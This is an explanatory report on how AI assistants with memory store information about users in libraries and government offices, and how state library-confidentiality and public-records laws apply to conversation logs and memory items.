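# Confidentiality and retention rules for AI assistants with memory in libraries and government

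## Assistants that remember, and the people who use them in public institutions

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out small tasks when asked in ordinary language. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 and 2026, a number of libraries and government offices began to run such assistants, some for the public and some for their employees. British citizens can ask one about government services in the government's phone app, officials in Massachusetts have their own version of ChatGPT, and a county library system in Utah has put an assistant in all five of its branches.

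Many assistants now store information about a user and draw on it in later conversations. This memory is convenient, but it also collects facts about people inside institutions that already have conflicting rules about such records. Librarians have a duty to keep what a person reads or asks confidential and to retain as little of it as they can, while officials have a duty to keep records of what they do and, often, to disclose them on request. An assistant in a city library can be subject to both duties. Someone therefore has to decide what it should retain, forget and disclose, and someone else needs a way to check.

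### What memory adds

Suppose a man with failing eyesight asks his library's assistant for mystery novels in large print and mentions that he has read all of Agatha Christie. A week later he signs in again and types only "anything new for me?" An assistant with memory offers large-print mysteries by writers other than Christie, while one without memory has to ask him what he likes.

The difference comes from a short entry, such as "needs large print, likes mysteries, has read Christie", which the software wrote on the Tuesday and gave to the language model with his new question a week later. That entry is a memory item, and it is a saved memory if the man can find it on a settings page and delete it. Software can also draw conclusions from several conversations, such as that he is probably retired and lives alone, and store them as inferred memories, which he may not be able to see in full.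 Most systems also keep a conversation log, which is the stored text of what he typed and the assistant's replies. If an assistant keeps a log for a year but never uses it to answer anything, the institution holds a record of the man but the assistant has no memory of him.

A librarian might also remember a patron, but an assistant's memory of him can be searched, copied and printed out for a lawyer.

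### Patrons and staff users

Patrons, the members of the public who use a library, often ask for help with things they would not discuss with a neighbour, and the library owes them confidentiality. A citizen who asks a government assistant about a disability benefit is in much the same position, but library law does not cover that conversation, so other privacy rules must protect it.

A staff user is an employee of a public institution who uses an assistant for official work. Staff users spend public money and make decisions in the public's name, so the public has a claim to see how they do it. The duties of confidentiality and openness both restrain the institution, even though they look contradictory. Together they stop it from exposing the people who come to it and from hiding what it does.

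Whether a person counts as a patron or a staff user depends on their role at the time. The American Library Association holds in its *Privacy and Confidentiality Q&A* that library employees deserve the same protection as any other user when they use the library themselves, but may have no right to privacy when they act as employees. A librarian who looks up divorce lawyers on a public terminal at lunch is a patron, but she is a staff user when she drafts the branch budget with the assistant that afternoon. If she used the same account both times, the memory items from both sessions are stored in one list.

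A harder and probably more common mixed case arises when staff enter information about somebody else, as they often do. A librarian might ask the assistant for help with a patron's question, or a caseworker might ask it to summarise a family's file. The work is official but the facts are private, so dividing users into two kinds doesn't settle how to treat the information. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* tries to prevent the problem by recommending that local policies forbid staff to enter borrowing histories, reference interactions or identifiable details into any AI system that the library has not formally approved for the purpose.

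### Privacy, confidentiality and the two kinds of record

Librarians distinguish between privacy and confidentiality, though people often use the words interchangeably. For the American Library Association, privacy in a library is the right to pursue a question without other people examining what it is about, so a stranger who reads over a patron's shoulder invades her privacy. Confidentiality is the library's duty, once it holds information that identifies a person, to keep that information private on the person's behalf. A clerk who passes on a patron's list of loans breaches that duty.

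The association adds that a library takes on this duty whenever its own procedures create records, such as computer sign-up sheets, lists of websites visited and research notes. An assistant's memory items fit easily among these, so a library that switches on memory creates records it must then protect.

A library record is information that links an identifiable person to what they borrowed, asked for or used in a library, though the exact definition varies by state. Daignault, Lim and Ferri (2026), in *Library Patron Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed all fifty states and the District of Columbia and found a statute everywhere except Kentucky and Hawaii, which have official opinions instead. Tennessee protects information that identifies a person as having requested or obtained "specific materials". Arkansas also lists database searches and reference queries. Utah's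 definition, quoted in the Uintah County Library's *Patron Information Confidentiality Policy*, covers any record of a publicly funded library that identifies a patron "when examined alone or with other records". Utah's definition would seem to cover the entry about the man with failing eyesight. It is less clear whether Tennessee's does, since "needs large print" is a fact about him and names no book.

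A public record is recorded information about official business that an institution must keep for a set time and may have to release. A retention schedule is an approved list of how long to keep each kind of record and when staff may destroy it. Some cities already assume that conversations with an assistant can be public records. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* warn staff that anything they enter into such a system may be subject to a Public Records Act request. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* (2026) raises the concern that the vendor, which supplies the assistant and often holds its data, may delete chat logs after 30 days, which is a problem if those logs were public records.

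One office can hold both private and public records. Under the Weber County Library System's *Privacy Notice*, patron records are private and cannot be obtained through routine records requests. The library system is part of county government, and some of its other records may be open to anyone who makes a proper request.

### Four ways out

Information that an institution holds about a person can leave it by four routes.

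- **Records request:** a member of the public asks a government body for its records under a freedom-of-information or public-records law, and the body must release them unless an exemption applies.
- **Subpoena:** a party to a legal case or investigation formally demands documents or testimony, often without a judge's prior approval, and the recipient can object in court before handing anything over.
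- **Search warrant:** a judge authorises the police to search a place or an account and take what the warrant describes, which leaves the holder little time to object.
- **Remark by the assistant:** the program brings up stored information in an answer, either to the user or to someone else who has sat down at the same account.

When a request, subpoena or warrant arrives, someone at the institution or the vendor can read it, call a lawyer and sometimes get it narrowed. But nobody reviews a remark in which the assistant reveals what it remembers, and the institution may never learn that it happened.

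### What three deployments disclose about memory

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the British government's published guidance. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, on Amazon servers in accounts that the government controls. The Government Digital Service announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that the assistant had launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that month. Users have to opt in to use the assistant.

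The October 2025 version of the Government Digital Service's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, dates from the trial period. It is fairly precise about logs. A code tied to the user's government sign-in groups their questions into a conversation history, so they can resume an old conversation in a later session. Users can clear the history from their device at any time, but the government's servers keep a copy for 12 months. The government will hand over data if the law requires it, for example under a court order. After the launch, the Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* still gave the retention period as 12 months. The notice does not cover memory in the narrower sense, including whether the assistant uses an old conversation to answer a question in a new one, or whether it makes summaries that outlast the log.

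Different parts of the same government have chosen different retention periods. Instead of twelve months, the *Privacy policy AI assistant trial* on the government's business site sets a period of 90 days for chat transcripts.

Anthropic announced that it would help build a second British assistant, for job seekers, designed to keep context between visits so that people need not start over each time. Users will control what it remembers and can opt out at any time. This is the clearest commitment on memory that any of these projects has made to citizens, but the announcement gives no retention period and does not specify whether opting out erases stored information or only stops the assistant from storing more.

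Massachusetts is the main example on the staff side. Governor Maura Healey announced in February 2026 that all of the executive branch's roughly 40,000 employees would get an assistant built on ChatGPT, under a three-year contract worth about $4.3 million a year. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data*, the assistant needs the data that caseworkers and benefits processors handle, including tax records and medical histories, to be useful to them. The state's technology secretary, Jason Snyder, told the same outlet that agencies with regulated data would get their own closed workspaces.

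The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* says the assistant will not learn from what employees type, because the state's workspace is walled off and OpenAI does not train public models on it. Two sentences later, it makes an exception for ChatGPT's memory feature, which "may retain specific, discrete information from prior interactions", such as preferences or the employee's role. Walling off the workspace protects this information from outsiders but does not limit how long it is kept. Elsewhere the state explains that it logs basic system activity for security and audit, but it does not say how long memory items are kept, how to view or delete them, or whether they are public records.

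The Weber County Library System in Utah introduced an AI assistant called BrAIny in 2026 at its five branches, which get about 18,000 visits a week. According to the Standard-Examiner's *Weber County Library System rolls out BrAIny AI program at all branches* (2026), it runs on the library's own hardware, patrons can have their accounts deleted, and the library has no access to those accounts. Running the system in house removes the outside vendor, which is a big improvement on the usual arrangement, but it also means that any subpoena or warrant comes to the library. The claim of "no access" would then hold up only if the accounts are encrypted with keys the library does not possess. The article does not cover how long the system keeps conversations or whether they carry over between visits, and a version of the library's privacy notice that predates the rollout does not mention an assistant.

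None of these documents contains any rule on memory, including how long an item lasts, whether deleting a conversation also deletes the items made from it, and who besides the user can read them. The institutions may well have unpublished internal rules, but a patron deciding what to type can't rely on those.

Library AI policies more broadly also tend to leave out patron use. *Accountability, Integrity*, a study of public library policies in the United States and Canada, scanned more than 200 library websites and found 16 AI policies, all about staff use. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reported that 9% of 327 surveyed public library workers said their library had an AI policy. Only 15 people answered the question about gaps in those policies, so the result is tentative, but 12 of them picked patron use. Wisconsin is a partial exception. Its Department of Public Instruction's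 *Data Privacy* guidance advises public libraries to set specific retention periods for users' data and to require its permanent deletion when a contract ends or an account closes.

The pressure to add memory will probably grow. America.gov, a federal portal that uses Google's AI and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, opened on 29 September 2026. It only gives information for now, but Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reported plans for forms, applications and renewals from 2027. To help complete a renewal rather than just explain it, an assistant needs the person's details, and people will not want to type them in every time.

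### Two invented cases

A patron signs in to her county library's assistant with her library card. The assistant has memory, and a vendor runs it on the vendor's own servers. She uses it on three visits and doesn't borrow a book on any of them. In March she asks which immigration form she needs to renew a work permit. In April she asks for a clinic that sees patients without insurance, and what papers to bring. In June she asks whether she would lose her car if she filed for bankruptcy.

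Each ordinary question a patron asks a library's AI assistant reveals little, but together her questions can suggest that she is a non-citizen, possibly ill, and in debt, even if she never says so. The American Library Association tells library workers to avoid "any inferences about users based on their library use", and an assistant that stores this conclusion has made exactly that kind of inference. An immigration officer, a creditor's lawyer, or a husband who uses the same account at home might want to see it. The memory also helps her, because she would rather not explain her situation from the beginning when she returns.

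An employee in a city's purchasing office has to write the scoring criteria for a snow-clearing contract, which set how many points a bid can earn for price, equipment and so on. He works on them with the city's assistant, which also has memory. Early on he remarks that the current contractor knows the hills and that newcomers always underestimate them, and the assistant stores "values local experience". A week later he asks for a draft in a new conversation, and the draft gives local experience 30 points out of 100. He cuts this to 25, and the city publishes the criteria.

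The current contractor wins by six points, and a losing bidder files a records request for everything related to how the city chose the criteria. By then the assistant's vendor has deleted the conversation log under its 30-day default, so the memory item is the only trace of where the 25 points came from. The same list of memories includes an entry about the man's Thursday dialysis appointments, which he had mentioned while trying to move a deadline.

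## What an assistant's memory contains and where it is stored

The language model inside an assistant does not change when someone talks to it, and it keeps nothing once the conversation is over. It writes each reply from the text it receives at that moment, called the prompt. Memory comes from ordinary software around the model, which saves some text after one conversation and adds it to the prompt of a later one. When the purchasing officer's assistant gave local experience 30 points, a program had stored the words "values local experience" and added them to the prompt with his request for a draft.

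### From one conversation to the next prompt

The first step is choosing what to keep. A user can request an item directly, by typing "remember that I need large print", but often a language model selects items from the conversation. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) built three memory designs for a privacy experiment, described in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. One of them uses Mem0, an existing memory program. Mem0 sends the whole exchange, including the assistant's replies, to a language model. The model extracts facts about the user and, for each one, adds it, uses it to update or delete an older item, or leaves the memory unchanged.

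In another design, the model writes a short paragraph after each conversation about what the user said and asked for, and the software adds it to the earlier paragraphs without rewriting them. The instructions tell the model to record only what the user said and to leave out the assistant's assumptions. Mem0's default instructions don't include this rule, so a guess the assistant states in conversation can be stored as a fact about the user.

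Before saving an item, software could check whether it is true and whether the institution may keep it. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on assistants that carry information forward, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call this check "the missing gate". They found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. A rule at this point would help a library most, since the library never has to protect a fact that the software didn't save.

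The software then stores the text, often with an index entry. In the third design, the index entry is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a summary. It lets the software find a summary about failing eyesight when a new question is about magnifying lamps, even if the two share no words. The index entry is a derived copy of the summary, so a program that deletes the summary has to delete the entry as well.

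When the user comes back, the first two designs fetch everything they have stored. The third compares each new message with the stored summaries and fetches the five most similar. The software then pastes the result into the prompt under a line such as "Information about the user from previous conversations", and the model generates its answer from the whole prompt. The user usually sees only the answer. If the vendor logs complete prompts, the log of the second conversation also contains memory items from the first.

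### Logs, memories and the model itself

These steps produce conversation logs, saved memories and inferred memories. Users can normally read their own logs, and the institution or the vendor can usually search them. Users can also see their saved memories, but often not all of the inferred ones, because the software keeps revising them.

Many assistants offer temporary chats, which the software leaves out of memory. Despite the name, the institution may still hold the text after the assistant stops using it.

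A conversation can also end up in the model if the vendor trains on it. Training adjusts the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds, so no user, institution or court can look up an entry for the conversation, and there is no simple way to remove one person's contribution. Massachusetts tells its employees that OpenAI does not train public models on what they type. A library patron has the same protection only if the library's contract provides it.

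### Microsoft 365 Copilot, May 2026

Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. According to the post summaries in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot*, customers were paying for 30 million Copilot seats by July 2026, and Britain's tax authority has trained 30,000 people to use it. Microsoft documents Copilot's memory in unusual detail, which makes it a good example for showing who controls which parts of an assistant's memory.

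Microsoft explained in its May 2026 documentation that Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder in the user's Exchange mailbox, which also holds her work email. Microsoft employee davidrobbins (2026) adds in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that each memory item is stored as a contact card. An investigator who collects an employee's memories therefore gets her address book too, and has to separate the two afterwards if he wants only the memories. He collects them with eDiscovery, the search tool that lawyers and compliance staff already use to find emails for lawsuits.

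| Stored information | Who can see it | What removed it in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | The user in the app; compliance staff by search | The user deleting the chat, or a retention policy, but a legal hold stops final deletion |
| Saved memory | The user in settings; administrators by search | The user or an administrator deleting that item |
| Details inferred from chat history | Administrators by search | The user deleting every chat that contained the detail (up to 7 days), or switching the feature off (30 days) |
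| Custom instructions, which the user writes herself | The user; administrators could not search them | The user; switching the feature off left them in place |
| Temporary chat | Compliance staff by search, as with any chat | The same rules as for other logs |

If an employee deletes a Copilot chat, the saved memories that came from it, which she can see, remain. Copilot's inferred memory of a detail, which she cannot see, disappears within a week if she deletes every chat in which she mentioned that detail.

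Microsoft warns that users can't tell from the app what the system has retained. A rule to delete chats after one day can take 16 days to finish, because the software moves each message to a second hidden folder and removes it from there on a timer. Compliance staff can search the messages until that final removal. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, administrators can also read a user's prompts and Copilot's replies in plain text when they send diagnostic logs to Microsoft on the user's behalf.

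Institutions had much less control over memories than over logs. In May, retention policies did not apply to memory. Microsoft gave the example of an organisation that has Copilot chats deleted after three months, while its users' memories remain. According to davidrobbins, legal holds did not cover memories either, so an employee whose mailbox was frozen for a lawsuit could still delete a memory item. The audit log did not record the use or changing of memory, and administrators could not limit what kinds of information Copilot stored. They could turn memory off for some or all users, or search for items and delete them.

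If the purchasing officer had worked in Copilot under those rules, in a city that deletes chats after three months, his conversation about the snow-clearing criteria would be gone by the fourth month, but the entry "values local experience" would still be in his mailbox. If he then deleted the item, perhaps only to remove the entry about his dialysis next to it, the city would have no log entry showing that either one had existed. The audit log would at most show that he had used Copilot on certain days, because it records the time of an interaction but not the text.

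### What has changed since

Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026), published on 21 August 2026, announced that retention for Copilot memory was due in September. Asböck (2026), a systems engineer, reported on 4 October in the post *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* that the feature had arrived. Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, still described it as coming in late October, so customers may have received it at different times.

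When a user edits or deletes a memory item, an organisation with such a policy keeps the earlier wording for a set period in a mailbox folder hidden from the user, where authorised staff can search it. This closes much of the gap in the purchasing case, because those staff could still find "values local experience" after the officer deleted it.

The new rule doesn't shorten how long an untouched memory lasts. Asböck explains that a saved memory still lasts until the user deletes it, and the roadmap entry likewise leaves active memory to Copilot. A records manager can therefore require the city to keep a deleted item for three years, but still can't require every item to expire after one. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the officer's work and his health, so if he deletes the entry about his Thursday appointments, the city will keep a copy that he can't find.

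Two omissions matter particularly for public bodies. The announcement lists only Microsoft's standard worldwide cloud, while many American agencies use separate government versions of the service. Neither Asböck nor the roadmap entry mentions legal holds, so the May limitation may still apply. A policy that keeps old versions for a fixed period is a weaker guarantee than a legal hold, which requires keeping everything until a case ends.

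Microsoft originally handled Copilot chats under the retention policies for Teams, its messaging program, and some organisations never moved to separate rules. Redmond reports that Microsoft is now taking Copilot out of those older policies. An agency that still relies on one policy for both will need a new one for Copilot, or its Copilot chats will no longer be covered.

Copilot has begun to take in more information. Microsoft's *MC1158329* (2025) scheduled the general release of personalisation from chat history for mid-September to late October 2026. A bigger change is "communication memory", described in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025), a repost of a Microsoft notice. Copilot summarises an employee's emails, chats and meeting transcripts and stores the highlights in her mailbox, with links to the sources because the summaries are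 sometimes wrong. The feature is on by default for employees with a paid Copilot licence, and Microsoft expects to finish the release by the end of December 2026.

Communication memory weakens the American Library Association's advice against entering patrons' details into unapproved AI systems. If a branch librarian emails a colleague about a patron's overdue books on bankruptcy, Copilot can make a memory item from the email even though she hasn't entered anything into Copilot. She can delete that item only by deleting the email. If the email is a public record that she must keep for several years, she has to keep the memory as well, unless an administrator turns off the whole feature.

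### Other products

Microsoft says its retention policies can also cover prompts and replies from other companies' assistants, including Google Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, if the organisation has chosen to capture that text. The copies are stored in the employee's mailbox, as Copilot's are. An agency that captures ChatGPT conversations therefore has a second copy of each one, which can remain after OpenAI deletes its own.

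Microsoft's tools capture only ChatGPT prompts and replies, not the entries made by ChatGPT's memory feature. An agency's lawyer who searched only the mailboxes would find Copilot's memory items but miss ChatGPT's.

Copilot's memory is at least stored in a mailbox system that the agency already administers. A library that runs its own assistant, as Weber County does, could build memory on a program like Mem0 and rewrite the instructions that tell the model which facts to extract. Microsoft's administrators lacked that control in May. The library would also be responsible for getting those instructions right.

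### How memory changes what people disclose

The assistant's use of memory affects what users later tell it. Kaneko and colleagues measured this with 300 simulated users, played by Claude Sonnet 5. Each had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance, taken from a real respondent in a US Census Bureau survey. Each user brought 80 requests, one per session, to an assistant that ran on one of four models: two versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

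In all runs, the assistant wrote a summary after every session. It could read earlier summaries during the conversation in one set of runs but not in the other. Afterwards the model read all of a user's summaries and guessed the 24 attributes. The researchers call the share it got right "leakage" and give less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income.

After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted more from the same summaries, with leakage of 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without. For the two models with openly available weights, Qwen and DeepSeek, memory also raised an AI evaluator's average ratings out of 5, from 3.1 to 4.2 for helpfulness and from 3.2 to 4.5 for coherence, meaning how well a reply followed on from earlier sessions.

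The 53.3% figure matters at least as much to a library as the difference. The assistant in those runs never looked at its summaries, yet someone reading them could still work out more than half of the details the researchers tested. Some of those details are easy to guess, such as that a person is a citizen. Even so, a library that stores summaries but stops the assistant from using them removes only about a tenth of the exposure.

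The extra six points came from a feedback loop. In one simulated case, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant took the shift work for granted, and the user accepted this and added a new detail, which went into the next summary. More than a third of the replies with memory carried forward something from an earlier session. Users said less overall when the assistant had memory because their sessions were shorter, but they were more precise. To test the loop, the researchers deleted the assistant's mentions of certain attributes for ten sessions. Users then disclosed those attributes less, and the drop was about twice as large as the effect of each mention on the next message would predict.

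The loop also recorded the assistant's mistakes. About 3% of the replies with memory carried forward a wrong value, such as the wrong occupation. Users corrected 31% of these errors. Another 45% went into the summary as if the user had agreed, although the model was instructed to leave out its own assumptions. When the researchers told users never to state their attributes, and discarded messages that did, corrections fell to 3% and the share of errors recorded rose to 68%. A user who wants to keep a fact private can't easily correct a false version of it.

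Declining to answer didn't work well either. Under the same restriction, simulated users who were not citizens refused to discuss citizenship 24% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. After a refusal, the model identified non-citizens correctly 39% of the time, up from 23%, and citizens 80% of the time, down from 94%. The refusal itself seems to have worked as a hint, but this is a correlation because the simulated users chose when to refuse. Their choices also reflect Claude's idea of what people find sensitive, and real patrons may differ.

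The researchers then ran a pilot with eight people, who each held 30 sessions about matters from their own lives. Memory switched on or off every five sessions, and participants were told not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model had inferred between three and six of the eight for each person. For every participant, it first guessed more attributes with memory on than with it off, and for seven of them it correctly guessed at least one thing they did not recall saying. Participants let 80% of the assistant's assumptions pass without comment. The pilot was too small to measure the size of the effect, but participants reacted much as the simulated users did.

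### The remedy that worked, and those that cost quality

Kaneko and colleagues tried to weaken the loop at several points, using Qwen and DeepSeek. Leakage is in percent, and the ratings are out of 5.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Instruction to the assistant | 53 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Anonymise each summary before storing it | 51 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
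| Anonymise each user message | 49 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Reject messages that state an attribute | 53 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Reject messages that even hint at one | 47 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The successful remedy was a short instruction not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user brought it up. The instruction still allowed the assistant to draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred before. A vendor could add such an instruction right away. The two rejection filters were deliberately unrealistic. They discarded whole messages, and the stricter one needed to know the user's true attributes in advance.

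Anonymising each summary lowers coherence by a full point, because the assistant can't follow up on what the software has removed, and it reduces leakage by only two points more than the instruction does. On these numbers the instruction is the better choice, but it only brings leakage back to 53%, the level of an assistant that ignores its memory. The main runs kept every summary for all 80 sessions, so they don't measure the effect of an expiry date, the tool libraries have traditionally used.

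A related comparison, with a different model playing the users, gives some support for having an assistant consult less of its memory. With DeepSeek, memory raised leakage by 8 points when the assistant received all its summaries and by 3 when it received only the five most relevant. Quality also fell somewhat.

### The patron's three visits

Suppose the county library's vendor, as is common, logs each conversation, writes a summary, extracts separate facts, and indexes all of it under the patron's account.

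In March she asks about renewing her work permit. The vendor's software logs the exchange and stores "renewing a work permit". In April she asks for a clinic that sees people without insurance. The software adds the March entry to the prompt, and the assistant mentions that the clinic accepts a foreign passport as identification. The summary now contains a cue about her nationality that came from the assistant's reply. In June she asks whether she would lose her car in a bankruptcy. With both earlier entries in its prompt, the assistant begins its answer with "since you're out of work at the moment". She has a job that doesn't provide insurance, but she wants to know about the car, so she doesn't correct it.

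At the end of June the following would exist:

- three conversation logs, with dates and times;
- three summaries, the last of which describes her as unemployed;
- saved memories such as "renewing a work permit", "needs a clinic for uninsured patients" and "has a car, considering bankruptcy";
- inferred memories such as "probably not a citizen", "in debt" and "unemployed";
- an index entry for each summary and memory item;
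- copies of the earlier items inside the April and June prompts, if the vendor logs complete prompts;
- the account record that links all of this to her library card.

She borrowed nothing, so the library's lending system has no record of the three visits. The vendor's servers hold the rest, and the settings page would probably show her only the third item on the list.

If she deleted all three chats and the vendor followed Copilot's rules of May 2026, the inferred memories would disappear within a week and the saved ones would stay. If she deleted the saved ones too, under a policy like the one Microsoft has since introduced, the old wording would remain in a folder she cannot open. Someone who later read it would learn, correctly, that she was renewing a work permit, had no insurance and was thinking about bankruptcy. They might also read that she was unemployed, with no sign in the entry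 that the assistant had made that up.

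## Which memories the law keeps confidential

No federal statute specifically protects library records, so whether the memory items from the patron's three visits are protected depends on which state her library is in. State legislators mostly wrote their rules with loans in mind, so the rules may not cover the entry "has a car, considering bankruptcy", which names no book, involves no loan, and is stored on a vendor's server.

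The best guide to these rules is the fifty-state survey by Daignault and colleagues, which describes the law as of December 2025. The EveryLibrary Institute, a library policy group, first issued it as a report (Price, *New Report From EveryLibrary Institute*, 2026). Most of the statutes define a protected record and forbid the library to disclose it except with the patron's written consent, under a court order or subpoena, or for the library's own operation.

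Kentucky and Hawaii, the two states without a statute, rely on official opinions that do not bind the courts. Kentucky's attorney general advised in 1981 that a library may refuse to disclose what a patron borrows, but a library that opens its records faces no penalty. In a 1990 opinion included in the American Library Association's *State Privacy Laws Regarding Library Records*, Hawaii's Office of Information Practices reasoned that loans reveal a person's "thoughts, associations, or beliefs", and that releasing the records would tell the public almost nothing about the government. This argument fits a memory item better than many statutes do, because a question about bankruptcy shows what someone is thinking more directly than a loan does. But the office could reverse its position, and its opinion allows the library to disclose what patrons owe in fines.

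Many entries in the association's collection date from 2003 to 2009, which is another reason to check the official text. Its California entry lists registration and borrowing records as protected. The current statute, as Daignault and colleagues quote it, also protects database searches and "information requests, or inquiries", which would cover the patron's question about her car.

### Identifying the patron

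A memory stored under a library-card number identifies the patron. It is less clear whether the memory identifies her if the vendor replaces her name with a code and stores "needs a clinic for uninsured patients" under user 48213. Anyone with the list that matches codes to cards can still identify her. In a small town, people may recognize her without the list from memories that mention a work permit, a clinic and a possible bankruptcy.

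New Mexico's *Library Privacy Act* (1989) covers information that identifies a patron "when combined with other available information". Utah's definition, which allows combination with "other records", is nearly as broad. Idaho and Iowa count only combination with other *public* records. A vendor's private list matching codes to patrons may well not be a public record, so a coded memory item could fall outside their statutes even though the vendor can easily identify the patron.

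### Showing what she asked for

Most statutes also protect a record only if it shows something about the person's use of the library. Their wording varies so much that the same entry, "considering bankruptcy", has strong protection in one state and perhaps none in another.

| State | What the statute protects | Does it cover "considering bankruptcy"? |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | A patron's name linked to a subject she asked about | Yes, if the library holds it under her name |
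| California | Identifiable uses of library resources, information requests and inquiries | Yes |
| Ohio | Questions put to staff, and any identifiable information about a user of a library service | Yes, under the second part |
| New Mexico | Anything the library retains that identifies a person as a patron, alone or in combination | Yes, if the library "retains" it |
| Arkansas | Information showing that a patron requested "specific materials", including reference queries and database searches | Arguable |
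| Florida | Registration details, and who borrowed which items | Probably not |
| Oregon | Three kinds of record: named loans, names with contact details, and email addresses | Probably not under the library exemption |

Arkansas's definition of confidential library records is narrower than it looks. The definition, which *AR Public Library Laws Annotated 2025 2026* prints in full, lists reference queries and computer database searches, but only as examples of a patron requesting, using or obtaining specific materials. Daignault and colleagues think it would cover an AI program that a library runs to help people find or borrow books, but not a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. On that reading, the same assistant's conversations could be protected when it recommends mysteries but not when it explains bankruptcy.

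The library could reasonably reply that people have always brought questions like hers to reference desks, and that the legislature listed reference queries by name. The section that forbids disclosure also covers library records with "personally identifying details regarding the patrons", and it does not repeat the limit to specific materials.

Arkansas also has an unusually direct rule on deletion. Its public libraries must use a circulation system that deletes the link between a patron and an item once the patron returns it. The rule covers only circulation systems, so an assistant that stores "has read all of Agatha Christie" probably doesn't break it, but it does restore the deleted link.

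The Ohio Revised Code's *Releasing library record or patron information* protects what a person provides "to assist a library staff member to answer a specific question". The patron's three visits fit that description, except that an assistant isn't a staff member. But Ohio also protects "patron information", meaning personally identifiable information about anyone who has used a library service, and this covers the assistant's memories of the patron. Libraries may release library records for administrative purposes, such as moving them to a new system, but the permission doesn't mention patron information. Read literally, the statute would let a library send its loan histories to a new vendor but not its assistant's memories.

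### Oregon's short list

The Oregon Legislature's *Records; Public Reports and Meetings* exempts from disclosure "the records of a library, including" the three kinds in the table. The word "including" could mean that these are only examples, in which case memory items would be exempt too.

Officials read earlier versions of the text more narrowly. The Oregon Department of Justice (1995) advised that a patron's name without an address or telephone number was not exempt, so a library had to release it on request. Legislators added email addresses to the exemption in 2008, after a Florida library had to give thousands of them to a political consultant. According to the Oregon State Library's *Senate Bill 950 (Oregon Public Records)* (2008), Oregon libraries would have had to do the same without the change. A court might well expect legislators to add chat memories explicitly too, as they did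 with email addresses.

An Oregon library may be able to use other exemptions. One protects personal information whose release would be an unreasonable invasion of privacy, and the requester has to show that it wouldn't be. Another protects what people submit in confidence, provided that the public body promised in good faith not to disclose it and that disclosure would harm the public interest. A library that promises in its privacy notice to keep chats confidential therefore has a better case than one that doesn't. Bus passengers' electronic fare card records have their own exemption in the same law, which covers travel dates, locations and all other information relating to the cardholder.

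An Oregon exemption allows a library to refuse disclosure but does not require it to. The Justice Department quoted the state's manual, which says that "Exemptions do not prohibit disclosure." It suggested that library policies should probably allow disclosure in response to either a court order or a law enforcement request. Multnomah County Library's *Confidentiality of patron records* (2021) accordingly treats the exemption as authority for the library to set its own policy. In New Mexico, anyone who releases a patron's record without her written consent or a court order is liable to her for damages. The laws of Kansas, Nebraska and Wyoming are closer to Oregon's and leave libraries a good deal of discretion.

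### An employer's request in 1997

A New York court once ruled on a service that had much in common with a library's AI assistant. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Southern Adirondack Library System, a cooperative of 30 libraries in four counties, ran the service, which was called Library Without Walls. Anyone with a library card and a personal identification number could use it to reach the internet from any computer, free, for 30 minutes at a time. The company Quad/Graphics noticed unusually high long-distance telephone bills and suspected that employees were misusing its computers.

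A company that forbade personal use of its computers filed a request under New York's Freedom of Information Law for the identification numbers that a library system had issued to the company's employees. The library system refused under the state's confidentiality statute, and the court agreed. The Southern Adirondack Library System's *Disclosure of Library Records* (2023) still quotes the court's reasoning that if the employer succeeded, "the door would be open" to a parent who wanted to know what a child was viewing online, or to a husband or wife curious about a spouse.

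The court protected these employees' identities, even from the owner of the computers, because they had used the library's internet service. They did not need to have borrowed anything. The statute, reproduced in the New York State courts' *Library records (CPLR 4509)*, covers any library record with identifying details, "including but not limited to" database searches and reference queries. Daignault and colleagues conclude that patrons' conversations with an assistant run for them by a New York library system are likely to be private too.

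That seems right, within limits. A county trial court decided the case, so other courts need not follow it. The company made its request under the records law, and New York's statute allows disclosure under a subpoena or court order, so an employer who sued might have had more success. The library system also held the disputed numbers itself. If a vendor had held them, the company could have asked the vendor.

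### What running the library permits

When the patron types her question, the library's vendor receives it. In a state that forbids disclosure, the library needs a legal basis for that transfer, usually an exception for running the library. New York allows disclosure "to the extent necessary for the proper operation of such library", and New Jersey's wording is similar. Arizona, Colorado and North Carolina refer to "reasonable operation", and Minnesota to library purposes. Daignault and colleagues point out that New York and New Jersey leave the phrase undefined, and worry that libraries could use it to share patrons' records with AI companies.

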